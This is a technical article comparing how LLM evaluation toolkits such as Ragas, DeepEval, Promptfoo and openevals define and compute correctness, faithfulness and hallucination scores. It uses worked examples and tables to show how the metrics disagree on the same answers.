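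In 2020, researchers who reported a hallucination in a summary meant only that the article did not support some of the text. Today they could also mean that the text is false or that the model ignored an instruction. If ten of a model's 100 answers count as hallucinations, readers cannot tell from that number whether to correct the facts, supply better documents or rewrite the prompt. Liu and colleagues make the same point about a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%", since the figure does not show which errors became rarer. Readers therefore need each paper to define the term, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proportion of papers that do so explicitly has fallen steadily since 2021.

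## Since 2023: how toolkits score correctness

Toolkit makers use "correctness" about as loosely as researchers use "hallucination", but their documentation usually shows what each metric compares an answer with. Most correctness metrics compare the answer with a reference answer. Others give an LLM judge only the question and the answer, so the judge relies on what it learned in training.

### Exact match and other text comparisons

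The simplest check is exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. In OpenAI's *Working with evals*, an application sorts support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other", and the check compares each reply with a human-assigned label. For the ticket "My monitor won't turn on!", "Hardware" passes, but "This is a hardware problem" fails even though it names the correct category.

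A looser check passes any reply that contains the reference answer. In OpenAI's example, the question asks what year Barack Obama was first elected president, and any reply that includes "2008" counts as correct. The check accepts full sentences, but it would also accept "in 2012, not 2008". Fuzzy match is looser still. *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a guide from Portkey, which sells tools to LLM developers, says it passes a reply if either the reply or the reference answer contains the other, so "200" would pass because "2008" contains it.

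Developers can also use Levenshtein distance, the number of characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024) shows why this works badly. The reference answer is "You can return items within 30 days of purchase", and a chatbot leaves out "of purchase". This correct reply is 12 edits away from the reference, while a wrong reply that promised 90 days would be only one edit away.

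OpenAI recommends text comparison where good answers vary little, as in multiple-choice questions, and an LLM judge where they vary widely. It warns that judges make mistakes, and advises developers to check a judge against human grades before relying on it and preferably to judge with a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

### OpenAI's factuality template

OpenAI created the repository for Evals, its open-source evaluation framework, in January 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. OpenAI scheduled a later hosted service, also called Evals, to shut down on November 30, 2026, but other toolkits still use the open-source framework's template for grading factuality. The judge receives a question, an expert's answer and the submitted answer, with instructions to ignore style, grammar and punctuation, and then chooses one of five categories.

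OpenAI's 2024 guide and *Factuality*, part of the documentation for the open-source testing toolkit Promptfoo, give these categories different scores. The example replies below answer the question about returns, whose reference answer is "You can return items within 30 days of purchase".

| Category | Example reply | Promptfoo's default score | OpenAI's score in the 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
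| Subset of the reference answer | You can return items | 1 | 0.5 |
| Superset of the reference answer | You can return items within 30 days of purchase, at any branch | 1 | 0 |
| Same details | Items can go back up to 30 days after you buy them | 1 | 1 |
| Disagreement | You can return items within 14 days of purchase | 0 | 0 |
| Immaterial difference | You can return items within 30 days | 1 | 1 |

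The two sets of scores differ most on the superset, a reply that agrees with the reference answer and adds something to it. OpenAI's guide gives it the same score as a contradiction because the aim there is to catch hallucinations, while Promptfoo gives it full marks. Neither score depends on whether the addition is true, since the judge checks it only for consistency with the reference answer. Promptfoo's default would therefore pass a reply in which the chatbot invented a £10 voucher for every return, and OpenAI's scores would penalise a chatbot for mentioning returns at any branch even if they were possible.

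The categories also overlap. A judge could reasonably call "You can return items within 30 days" a subset, because it omits "of purchase", or decide that the omission doesn't matter. Both choices give the same result in Promptfoo, but in OpenAI's guide the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

In the 2024 guide, OpenAI also tested a judge that gave numerical ratings instead of choosing a category. It took 629 questions about short passages and had GPT-4o, its main model in 2024, make up answers without seeing the passages. After OpenAI removed yes-or-no answers, 270 remained. A judge rated each one from 1 to 10 against the reference answer, and OpenAI converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Every answer should have scored 0. On average, the judge's scores were 95.35% of the way from 1 to 0, but this fell to 92.10% when the judge also wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning showed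 that the judge was awarding partial credit by standards of its own. Categories limit this because the developer decides how much each one is worth.

The percentages are weak evidence of how good the judge was overall, because all 270 answers were supposed to be wrong. A judge that gave every answer the lowest rating would have scored 100%. A fair test would also include correct answers worded differently from the reference.

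### Judges with a general instruction

Other toolkits give the judge a broader instruction. In LlamaIndex, an LLM such as GPT-4 sees the question and decides whether the generated answer matches the reference answer. A match could mean that the answer agrees with everything in the reference or only that it reaches the same conclusion, so the score depends as much on the judge's prompt as on the definition.

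LangChain, which makes software for building LLM applications, publishes a package of ready-made judges called openevals. As of April 2026, PyPI's *OpenEvals* page describes a correctness prompt that requires "accurate and complete information". The judge returns true or false by default. In the page's example, the reference answer is that the price of "doodads" fell by 50% in a year, but the application replies that it rose by 10%, so the judge returns false.

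The reference answer is optional in this prompt, although the same documentation's advice on RAG treats correctness as requiring one by definition. A developer who leaves the field empty still gets a score called "correctness", but the judge has no reference answer to check the response against.

Developers can replace the true-or-false verdict with a score between 0 and 1, or with a fixed set of scores. The ready-made prompts do not define the intermediate scores, so developers have to define them. One example on the page gives 0.5 to any wrong answer that mentions doodads, such as one that gives a price of $10 when the reference price is $15. An average of 0.5 under this rule could mean that every answer was wrong but on topic.

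In DeepEval, developers usually build a correctness metric with G-Eval, a method for turning a written criterion into a score. Ip describes the procedure:

1. The developer gives the judge a task and a criterion, such as whether the output agrees with the reference answer.
2. The judge expands the criterion into a list of evaluation steps.
3. The toolkit puts these steps into a prompt together with the test-case fields the developer selected, and the judge gives a score from 1 to 5.
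4. If the judge model reveals how likely it was to give each score, the toolkit can calculate a weighted average.

The formula for the last step is:

- Weighted score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

Suppose the judge gives a 3 with probability 0.6, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The weighted score is 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5, while the most likely single score is 3. Ip explains that models tend to favour 3 on this scale, and the weighted score separates some answers that would otherwise all receive a 3.

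What kind of correctness G-Eval measures depends on which fields the developer selects. Ip's sample metric, which scores coherence, passes only the output to the judge. A developer who adapted that sample to measure correctness would need to add the reference answer to the list of fields, or the judge would not receive it.

Ip considers G-Eval more accurate than methods that count shared words but says it can be unreliable because asking an LLM for a number is arbitrary. For clear-cut criteria, Ip recommends a decision tree in which the judge answers one narrow question at a time and each path ends in a fixed score. For the returns question, the tree could first check whether the number of days matches and give 0 if it doesn't.

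### Ragas factual correctness

Ragas, an open-source toolkit for testing RAG applications, counts claims instead of asking for an overall verdict. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, as it stood in August 2026, describes how an LLM splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims and checks which ones they share. Each claim falls into one of three groups:

- True positives (TP) = claims in the answer that are also in the reference answer
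- False positives (FP) = claims in the answer that are not in the reference answer
- False negatives (FN) = claims in the reference answer that are not in the answer

The metric then calculates:

- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the Ragas documentation's example, the answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The reference answer also includes its height, 1,000 feet. The location is a true positive and the missing height is a false negative, so precision is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 and recall is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. Ragas reports F1 by default, but a developer can choose precision or recall instead, so the same answer can have a factual correctness of 0.67, 1.0 or 0.5.

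Under this metric, a claim counted as a "false positive" can be true. With its antennas, the Eiffel Tower is about 1,083 feet high. Suppose an answer gives the location and this more accurate height, and the judge treats 1,083 and 1,000 feet as different claims. There is then one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The answer would have scored higher without the height. Like FActScore, the metric checks claims against a chosen text, but a reference answer of one or two sentences contains far fewer facts than Wikipedia.

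Two settings control how the LLM splits the text. One of them, atomicity, determines how finely it divides a sentence. In the documentation's example, a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes three claims at high atomicity: he was a German theoretical physicist, he developed the theory of relativity, and he contributed to quantum mechanics. At low atomicity, it stays a single claim. If an answer repeated this sentence but replaced quantum mechanics with botany, two of its three claims would match at high atomicity, for an F1 of 0.67. At low atomicity, its only claim would be partly wrong, and a strict judge would give it 0.

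Coverage determines how much detail the claims keep. At low coverage, a sentence about Marie Curie yields only the claims that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity. These claims omit her Polish origin, so an answer that got her nationality wrong would lose no points. Changing either setting can raise or lower an application's score even when its answers stay the same.

### Ragas answer correctness

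Ragas has another metric with a very similar name. Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, in the documentation for version 0.3.9, combines the F1 score for claims with semantic similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. To calculate the similarity, a model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the toolkit measures how close the two lists are. The final score is a weighted average:

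- Answer correctness = (weight × F1) + ((1 − weight) × semantic similarity)

In the documentation's example, the reference answer is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the application answers that he was born in Spain in 1879. The year is a true positive, Spain a false positive and Germany a false negative, so F1 is 0.5. Because the sentences are otherwise almost the same, their similarity would probably be high. If it were 0.9 and had the same weight as F1, answer correctness would be 0.70, higher than F1 alone even though the answer gets the country wrong.

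Similarity can also lower the score of a correct answer. Another example compares "Jan 15, 1967" with "January 15, 1967" as the date of the first Super Bowl, and the score is 0.95. If the judge recognised the two dates as the same, F1 was 1, and the abbreviation reduced the score by 0.05 by lowering similarity.

Factual correctness needs the answer and a reference answer, while answer correctness also needs the question, according to *Evaluating RAG with Ragas*, a guide from the software company Alauda. Without the question, a one-word answer such as "Paris" may be hard to turn into a claim. Alauda also warns that the names and behaviour of Ragas metrics change between releases. It advises developers to stay on one version and to compare scores only if the judge, embeddings and prompts are the same.

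Some outside evidence suggests that counting claims works better than asking for a single verdict. In the 2025 paper *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 questions with known answers and had an LLM write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. In one example, successive versions moved the American declaration of independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then changed the year to 1781, and eventually had it end Spanish instead of British rule. A good metric should score each version lower than the one before. Ragas factual correctness tracked the errors more closely than LLM judges did. Among the judges, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 reached a correlation of −0.74 between errors and scores, where −1 would be perfect.

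The comparison in this experiment was easier than it often is in practice, because the reference answers were correct and every factual change made an answer worse. The experiment did not test how the metrics score answers that add true information, or how well they work when the reference answer is wrong.

### Correctness without a reference answer

Some correctness metrics need no reference answer, which makes them convenient for live applications, where users ask questions that no tester has prepared for. One is the Correctness evaluator in Phoenix, Arize's toolkit. As of November 2026, it gives the judge the question and the response but no supporting documents, whereas the instructions in Arize's guide, described earlier, include a reference text.

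Arize's correctness evaluator labels a response "correct" only if it is factually accurate, addresses every part of the question and contains no contradictions. Otherwise, the response is "incorrect" and scores 0. A response that answers half of a question accurately therefore gets the same score as one that is entirely false. Arize suggests the evaluator for general knowledge and for "a quick gut-check", and recommends its Faithfulness evaluator for answers based on retrieved documents.

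Galileo, a company that sells evaluation software, offers a metric called Correctness that was formerly called Factuality. It sends the response to GPT-4o several times, and each time the model reasons step by step and answers yes or no to whether the response is accurate. The score is:

- Correctness = number of "yes" answers ÷ number of answers

If GPT-4o answers yes four times out of five, the score is 0.8. This differs from the share of claims that are true, because a long response with one wrong date could score 0 if the judge noticed the error every time. It also isn't the probability that the response is true, since a judge that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every vote and give a false response a score of 1.0.

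Galileo describes its correctness metric as a way to find "open-domain hallucinations", meaning factual errors unrelated to any particular document. Huang and colleagues call these factuality hallucinations. A low correctness score in Galileo is therefore a sign of hallucination, and a separate metric, Context Adherence, covers faithfulness to supplied documents.

The software company Splunk documents an almost identical Correctness evaluator. As of August 2026, it also uses several GPT-4o judgements but reports only true or false, so users can't see whether the votes were close. Like Galileo, Splunk distinguishes correctness from faithfulness to the context. Yet when correctness is low, both companies suggest telling the model to keep to the context. That should make the model more faithful, but it improves accuracy only if the documents are accurate.

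None of these judges can verify a fact that was missing from its training data, such as an event after training ended or, probably, a shop's internal refund policy. For such facts, the judge can only estimate whether the response sounds plausible. For critical applications, Splunk recommends also checking facts against a trusted database.

### Three correct replies and their scores

The shoe shop shows how much the choice of metric matters. The stored reference answer is that the customer has 30 days to get a refund, free of charge. Suppose the chatbot gives one of these replies, each of which is true:

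- **True addition:** "You have 30 days to get a refund, free of charge, and any branch will accept the shoes."
- **Omission:** "You have 30 days to get a refund."
- **Outdated reference:** "You have 14 days to get a refund, free of charge." The shop has shortened the limit, but nobody has updated the reference answer.

The table assumes that the judge follows its instructions and treats each detail as one claim.

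| Metric | True addition | Omission | Outdated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply contains "30 days" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Factuality template, Promptfoo's default | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Factuality template, OpenAI's 2024 scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ragas factual correctness, precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ragas factual correctness, recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ragas factual correctness, F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

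The reply with the true addition makes three claims, including both claims in the reference answer, so its precision is 2 ÷ 3 and its recall is 2 ÷ 2. Ragas answer correctness would take a weighted average of each reply's F1 score, calculated the same way, and its semantic similarity to the reference answer, which is likely to be high for all three replies.

Scores from judges with a general instruction are harder to predict. Given the reference answer, the openevals judge should fail the omission, because its prompt requires completeness, and the 14-day limit, because it contradicts the reference. It may or may not pass the true addition. Under LlamaIndex's definition, the scores for both the addition and the omission depend on what the judge counts as a match. A developer using G-Eval can add a rule about additions to the criterion, but the rule can only be to ignore or penalise them, because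 the judge cannot check whether other branches accept returns.

Phoenix and Galileo would not penalise the 14-day reply for contradicting the stored answer, because their judges are not given that answer. But the judges have no information about the shop's policy either, so they might rate a false reply promising 60 days as equally plausible. They would probably miss the omission too, since nothing in the question suggests that returns are free. They can do better with public facts. If a reference answer names a company's former chief executive, a judge may still accept a reply naming the new one, provided the change happened before the judge's training ended.

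Every reference-based metric in the table penalises the 14-day reply, and each would give full marks to a chatbot that repeated the old policy word for word. A developer who updated the chatbot's documents but not its test answers would see correctness scores fall and might undo the update.

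## Since 2023: how toolkits score hallucination and faithfulness

An outdated reference answer does not affect a faithfulness metric, because the metric compares the reply with the retrieved documents. If the shoe shop's chatbot had retrieved the new 14-day policy, its 14-day reply would have counted as faithful.

Toolkits use different tests for whether a reply is faithful to its source documents. Ragas requires the documents to support every claim in the reply, while DeepEval by default requires only that they not contradict any.

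### Ragas: the share of claims that the context supports

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described a faithfulness metric with three steps:

1. An LLM reads the question and the answer, and writes one or more short statements for each sentence of the answer.
2. The LLM reads the retrieved context and decides whether it supports each statement. It gives a brief explanation before each "yes" or "no".
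3. The toolkit divides the number of supported statements by the number of all statements.

As a formula:

- Faithfulness = claims that the context supports ÷ all claims in the answer

In the example from Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the retrieved text describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The application answers that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. This answer contains two claims, and the text supports the country but not the date, so faithfulness is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

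A judge that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to answer "no" both when the text contradicts a claim and when it doesn't mention it. Suppose the answer gave the right date but added that Einstein was born in Ulm. This is true, but the retrieved text doesn't mention Ulm, so the score would be 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The metric therefore penalises extrinsic hallucinations as heavily as intrinsic ones.

The score also depends on how much the judge infers. In another example from the Ragas documentation, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place. The retrieved text gives the date of the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" but never mentions the name "Super Bowl". The answer still scores 1.0, apparently because the judge treated both names as referring to the same game.

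That inference was harmless, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge may also accept claims that the documents don't support. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* warns that judges tend to mark true statements as supported. It recommends telling the judge that outside knowledge doesn't count as support, even when a claim is true, but that a paraphrase of the documents does. The instruction Es and colleagues published in 2023 contains neither rule.

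Ragas also lets developers use HHEM-2.1-Open instead of an LLM for the second step. This is a small, free classifier that the company Vectara trained to detect hallucinations. An LLM still has to extract the claims.

Some answers contain no claims, so scoring them would mean dividing by zero. Langfuse does not count "I don't know" as a claim, because penalising it would discourage a chatbot from admitting that its documents lack the answer. Langfuse's sample code gives such a reply a score of 1.0. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would therefore get a perfect faithfulness score, and so would one that answered "How long do I have to return this?" with "Our refund policy covers orders".

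### How Es and colleagues tested the metric

Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which the model they used had not seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question about the introduction to each page and answered it twice, once with the introduction and once without. Two people then judged which answer was more faithful to the page. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

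The table shows how often three automatic methods, all using ChatGPT, preferred the same answer as the annotators.

| Method | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Ragas: count the supported claims in each answer | 95% |
| Rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10 | 72% |
| Choose the more faithful of the two answers | 54% |

Choosing at random would have given about 50%, so asking ChatGPT to pick an answer was barely better than guessing. The rating method did better, but it sometimes gave both answers the same score. Es and colleagues broke these ties at random, which may explain some of the method's errors.

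The test was fairly easy, because one answer in each pair came from a model with no access to the page and no training on the event. It did not show whether the metric would detect one wrong date in an otherwise faithful answer, or whether an answer that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.7. *ragR* (2026), which recreates the Ragas metrics for the programming language R, compared them with two human annotators on three document collections. The metrics generally agreed with the annotators, but less closely on identifying unsupported statements.

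### Datadog's formula for the same metric

Datadog, which sells application monitoring software, lets customers run Ragas metrics on live traffic. In Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, as of May 2025, the last step in calculating faithfulness is to divide "the number of contradicting statements" by the total number of statements. Ragas instead divides the number of supported statements by that total.

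Both formulas give 0.5 for the Einstein example, because one of its two claims is supported and the other is contradicted. But an answer with five supported claims would score 1.0 in Ragas and 0 under Datadog's formula. If the context neither supported nor contradicted any of the five claims, both formulas would give 0, which is the worst possible score in Ragas and the best possible score under Datadog's formula.

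The formula in Datadog's documentation is probably a mistake. Datadog says the score measures how consistent the output is with the context, which implies that higher is better, and refers readers to Ragas for details. A developer can check by scoring an answer copied from the context, which should score close to 1 if the software follows Ragas.

### DeepEval: the share of claims that the context does not contradict

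DeepEval's faithfulness metric also extracts claims and divides, but it has a different rule for which claims pass. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim is "truthful" if it does not contradict any fact in the retrieved context:

- Faithfulness = claims that the context does not contradict ÷ all claims in the answer

This is the lenient rule from Ip's guide, under which "no" lowers the score but "idk" does not. DeepEval's `penalize_ambiguous_claims` option, which is off by default, makes "idk" lower the score too. The table applies both settings to four answers about Einstein, using the same retrieved text as before.

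| Answer | Ragas | DeepEval, default | DeepEval, option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Germany on 14 March 1879 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| He was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He was born in Germany and played the violin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| He was born in Germany and had eleven sisters | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Einstein did play the violin, but he had only one sister. The retrieved text mentions neither fact, so each metric treats the true addition and the false one alike. By default, DeepEval counts only intrinsic hallucinations. With the option on, it also counts extrinsic ones and gives the same scores as Ragas in this example.

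In one case, the default setting gave a perfect score to an answer with no support at all. The developer eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, describes asking a RAG system how a phone sets up a data session on a 5G network. The system wrote a detailed technical answer, but its search had retrieved only entries from a table of contents, such as the fact that a document has a section on session management. The judge answered "idk" for all 20 claims:

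- Default score = (20 claims − 0 contradicted) ÷ 20 = 1.00
- Score with the option on = (20 claims − 0 contradicted − 20 "idk") ÷ 20 = 0.00

DeepEval's explanation for the default score was that the output "fully aligns with the retrieval context". A table of contents contains few facts, so almost nothing could contradict it. Under this rule, a worse search can therefore produce a better score.

The option can also penalise good answers. In another of eyanpen's tests, the context described each step of the procedure, and the answer included a summary saying that several parts of the network have to cooperate closely. The judge answered "idk" because no passage directly confirmed the summary. RAG users often want summaries, so eyanpen suggests changing the judge's instructions to accept those that follow from the details, but warns that this also changes what the metric measures.

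Confident AI describes the metric inconsistently. An earlier version of its documentation called the metric "more concerned with contradictions", which matches the default rule. But according to the questions and answers at the end of DeepEval's current page, a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which is correct only with the option on. Confident AI's *Faithfulness*, written for users of its paid platform, likewise describes the judge as checking how many claims the context supports.

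The explanations could mislead even developers who turned the option on. According to DeepEval's 2026 changelog, unsupported claims lowered the score, but until a fix in version 4.0.2 the written explanation did not treat them as a reason.

Another setting limits how many facts the judge extracts from the retrieved text, starting with those it considers most important. Suppose a returns policy contains five facts, the limit is three, and the judge leaves out the deadline. A reply that gave the wrong deadline would not contradict any of the extracted facts, so it would pass by default. Under a rule that requires support, a reply with the right deadline would fail.

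DeepEval's developers attribute low faithfulness to the model that writes the answer, not to the search. Langfuse recommends looking at the unsupported claims first. If the context contained the right information, the model ignored it, but if it was missing, the search may have failed. In the 5G example the search had clearly failed, but a developer who saw the default score of 1.00 would have had no reason to investigate.

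### A third way to score the same answer

In September 2026, DeepEval added experimental support for Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. In one of the two Jev modes, it replaces the LLM judge completely. DeepEval sends it the whole answer and the retrieved context with three questions, and calculates a weighted average of the results:

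| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the context support every claim? | 2 |
| Is the answer free of contradictions with the context? | 1 |
| How much of the answer is grounded in the context? | 1 |

For the 5G answer, the ideal results would be 0, 1 and 0, because the context neither supported nor contradicted any of the claims. The score would be (2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The same answer can therefore score 1.00, 0.25 or 0.00 on DeepEval's faithfulness metric, depending on the settings.

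### DeepEval's hallucination metric

DeepEval's separate hallucination metric, which uses the stored context, counts documents instead of claims. For each document, the judge decides whether the output contradicts it, and the toolkit calculates:

- Hallucination score = documents that the output does not contradict ÷ all documents

In DeepEval's example, the only document describes a blond man in a brown shirt drinking from a public water fountain. The output, "A blond drinking water in public", leaves out the shirt and the fountain but doesn't contradict the document, so it should score 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

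Suppose the shoe shop's developer supplies two documents. One is the returns policy, which gives customers 30 days to get a full refund, and the other is about delivery times.

| Chatbot's reply | Documents supplied | Not contradicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to get a refund, and we'll send you a £10 voucher | Returns and delivery | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| You have 60 days to get a refund | Returns and delivery | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
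| You have 60 days to get a refund | Returns, delivery and eight irrelevant documents | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

The chatbot invented the voucher, but the reply gets a perfect score because the metric detects only inventions that conflict with a document, and neither document mentions vouchers. This is hard to reconcile with Ip's definition of a hallucination metric as one that finds "fake or made-up information".

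The second reply gives customers twice as long as the policy allows, but it still passes because its score of 0.5 meets the default threshold. Adding eight documents about other subjects raises the same reply's score to 0.9. More errors wouldn't necessarily lower the score. If the reply also got the cost of a return wrong, the returns policy would contradict it twice but still count as one document.

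The formula makes more sense if every document is relevant. Confident AI's older documentation explained that the context should be the "ideal segment" of a company's knowledge base for the question, so the share of it that conflicts with the output indicates how badly the model hallucinated. Developers can also turn on a strict mode, which fails any output that contradicts at least one document. It would catch the 60-day reply however many documents they added, but the voucher would still pass.

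Descriptions in other software can make the metric sound broader than it is. MLflow, an open-source platform for developing AI applications, can run DeepEval's metrics. As of May 2026, it described this metric as detecting when an LLM "fabricates information not present in the context". A developer who read only that description would expect the metric to catch the voucher.

The Jev mode also changes this metric. It scores whether the output agrees with every document, whether it is free of contradictions, and how much of it is consistent with the documents, again with weights of 2, 1 and 1. For the 60-day reply with ten documents, the first two scores should be close to 0. Even if the third were 0.9, the overall score would be only 0.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.23, so a reply that passes easily with an LLM judge would fail with Jev.

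### When a high hallucination score became good

In the older documentation, Confident AI gave the opposite formula for the hallucination metric:

- Old hallucination score = documents that the output contradicts ÷ all documents

In the earlier version, a perfect output scored 0 and the threshold was a maximum. In the current version, a perfect output scores 1 and the threshold is a minimum. The old direction suits the name better, since people normally expect a high hallucination score to mean more hallucination.

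The change probably came with version 4.2.0, dated August 24, 2026 (Ip, 2026, *deepeval 4.3.5*). DeepEval's changelog lists a breaking change in that version, meaning one that can disrupt existing code, and records that key metrics moved to standard scoring conventions that month. In version 4.2.1, released on September 3, the developers added a notice that higher scores were now better for some metrics. The changelog does not name these metrics, but the change in the hallucination metric's formula fits the description.

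Developers who kept the default threshold of 0.5 would see no difference in which outputs passed, because an output that contradicts half of its documents is exactly on the threshold in both versions. Other thresholds can cause serious errors after an upgrade. If a team had set the threshold to 0.2, an output could contradict at most one document in five and still pass. If the team upgraded without changing this number, an output that contradicted four documents in five would pass. Strict mode avoids this problem because it sets the threshold itself, at 0 in the old version and 1 in the new one.

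Comparing old scores with new ones also requires subtracting the old scores from 1. This conversion works only if the judge and the documents are the same. An application that scored 0.1 before the upgrade and 0.9 after it may not have changed.

Other projects still use the old direction. HexDocs' *Hallucination Metric* documents a version for the programming language Elixir in which lower scores are better. It recommends the metric for RAG systems, although DeepEval's developers warn against that use. Comet says that a score of 1.0 in its toolkit Opik means the judge found a hallucination. A team that moved from Opik to the current version of DeepEval would therefore have to reverse how it reads hallucination scores.

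DeepEval has also changed how it computes its hallucination score. An early version used Vectara's hallucination model instead of an LLM judge, according to the documentation at the time. In version 1.5.7, the developers replaced the stored context with the retrieved context as the evidence for the score so that users could run several metrics on the same test case, according to the 2024 changelog. The current version requires the stored context again. A published DeepEval hallucination score is therefore difficult to interpret without the version number.

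### Verdicts on whole answers

Other toolkits give one verdict on the whole answer. In LangChain's openevals package, for example, the judge uses a hallucination prompt to check whether the output contains information that the context does not support. By default the judge returns only true or false, so one unsupported claim should fail an otherwise accurate answer.

A result of "true" can mean a good answer or a bad one, depending on the judge. In the examples on the openevals page on PyPI, the correctness judge returns "false" for a wrong answer, while the fairness judge returns "true" for a biased one. Developers therefore need to check which result means a hallucination before they calculate a pass rate.

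The context is optional in this prompt, just as the reference answer is optional in the package's correctness prompt. Without context, the judge checks something closer to factuality than faithfulness. According to Comet, context is also optional in Opik. In Comet's example, the judge receives no documents and must decide whether Paris is the capital of France and famous for the Eiffel Tower.

Openevals has a separate groundedness check, which measures how far the response agrees with the retrieved context. Agreement could mean that the context supports the response or only that it doesn't contradict it, and judges may apply different standards. One example of a custom hallucination prompt pairs the context "It is early evening" with the output "The sky is red". The context makes a red sky plausible, but a strict judge would call the claim unsupported.

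Strands Agents, Amazon's toolkit for building AI agents, has a faithfulness evaluator that uses a model to judge the agent's most recent turn against the conversation so far. The model comes from Amazon's Bedrock service by default. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* defines five score levels, including 0 for significant fabrications or unsupported claims, 0.25 for a mostly unfaithful response with some grounded parts, and 0.5 for a mixed one. An unsupported claim can therefore lower the score even if nothing contradicts it, but the judging model decides by how much.

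Langfuse argues against ratings of this kind because they can change from one run to the next and do not show which claim failed. It prefers a yes-or-no decision on each claim, with ordinary code calculating the share of claims that pass. Es and colleagues found that counting claims worked better than a 0-to-10 rating, which supports this advice, although they tested only one model from 2023.

DataRobot, which sells software for building AI applications, presents a single check as a test of faithfulness, groundedness and hallucination. The developer supplies a passage, which the agent receives as part of its prompt. The judge gives the answer a 1 if the passage fully supports it, or a 0 if the answer adds an unsupported claim.

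The table compares these metrics on an answer with ten claims. The evidence supports nine of them and neither supports nor contradicts the tenth.

| Metric | Evidence | What the judge assesses | Result for the ten-claim answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | Retrieved context | Each claim | 0.9 |
| DeepEval faithfulness | Retrieved context | Each claim | 1.0 by default, 0.9 with the option on |
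| DeepEval hallucination | Stored context | Each document | 1.0 |
| Openevals hallucination prompt | Context, if supplied | The whole output | Hallucinated |
| Strands Agents faithfulness | Conversation history | The latest turn | One of five levels, chosen by the judge |
| DataRobot faithfulness | Passage in the agent's prompt | The whole answer | 0 |

Verdicts on whole answers also penalise length. Suppose each claim an application makes has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The average Ragas score would be 0.98 at any answer length, but DataRobot's check would fail about 18% of ten-claim answers and about 64% of fifty-claim answers. A developer who asked the application for more detail would see far more failures, even though each claim was as reliable as before.

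## Where the definitions agree and diverge on the same answers

Developers often run a correctness metric and a faithfulness metric on the same answers, and the two can rank those answers in opposite orders. The following hypothetical example shows how.

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a laptop. The limit is now 14 days, and the reference answer is "14 days". But the chatbot's search retrieves an old policy page, which gives the limit as 30 days. Return shipping is free, although neither the old nor the current policy mentions it.

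### Five answers and five scores

The table scores five possible answers in five ways, and a higher score is better in every column.

- Reference-based correctness is the F1 score from Ragas' factual correctness metric, which compares the answer's claims with those in the reference answer.
- Reference-free correctness is the verdict of an LLM judge that receives only the question and the answer.
- Support-based faithfulness is the share of claims that the retrieved policy supports, as in Ragas' faithfulness metric.
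- Contradiction against curated context is DeepEval's hallucination score, with the current policy as the only document. An answer that does not contradict the policy scores 1.
- Factual precision is the share of claims that are true.

| Answer | Reference-based correctness | Reference-free correctness | Support-based faithfulness | Contradiction against curated context | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
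| 30 days | 0 | Probably 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 1 | Probably 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 days, and return shipping is free | 0.67 | Probably 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 days | 0 | Uncertain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | None | 1 | None |

The reference-free scores are estimates, because the judge has no information about this shop. The other scores follow from the formulas if the judge treats each number as the exact limit. A judge could instead count "14 days" as supported by the old policy, because a customer who has 30 days to return a laptop also has 14.

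"30 days" repeats the retrieved policy, so it is perfectly faithful, but it is wrong. A judge without the policy would probably accept it because many shops allow 30 days. "14 days" is correct but contradicts the retrieved policy, so its faithfulness is 0. A developer who used faithfulness alone would choose "30 days", and the customer could lose a refund as a result.

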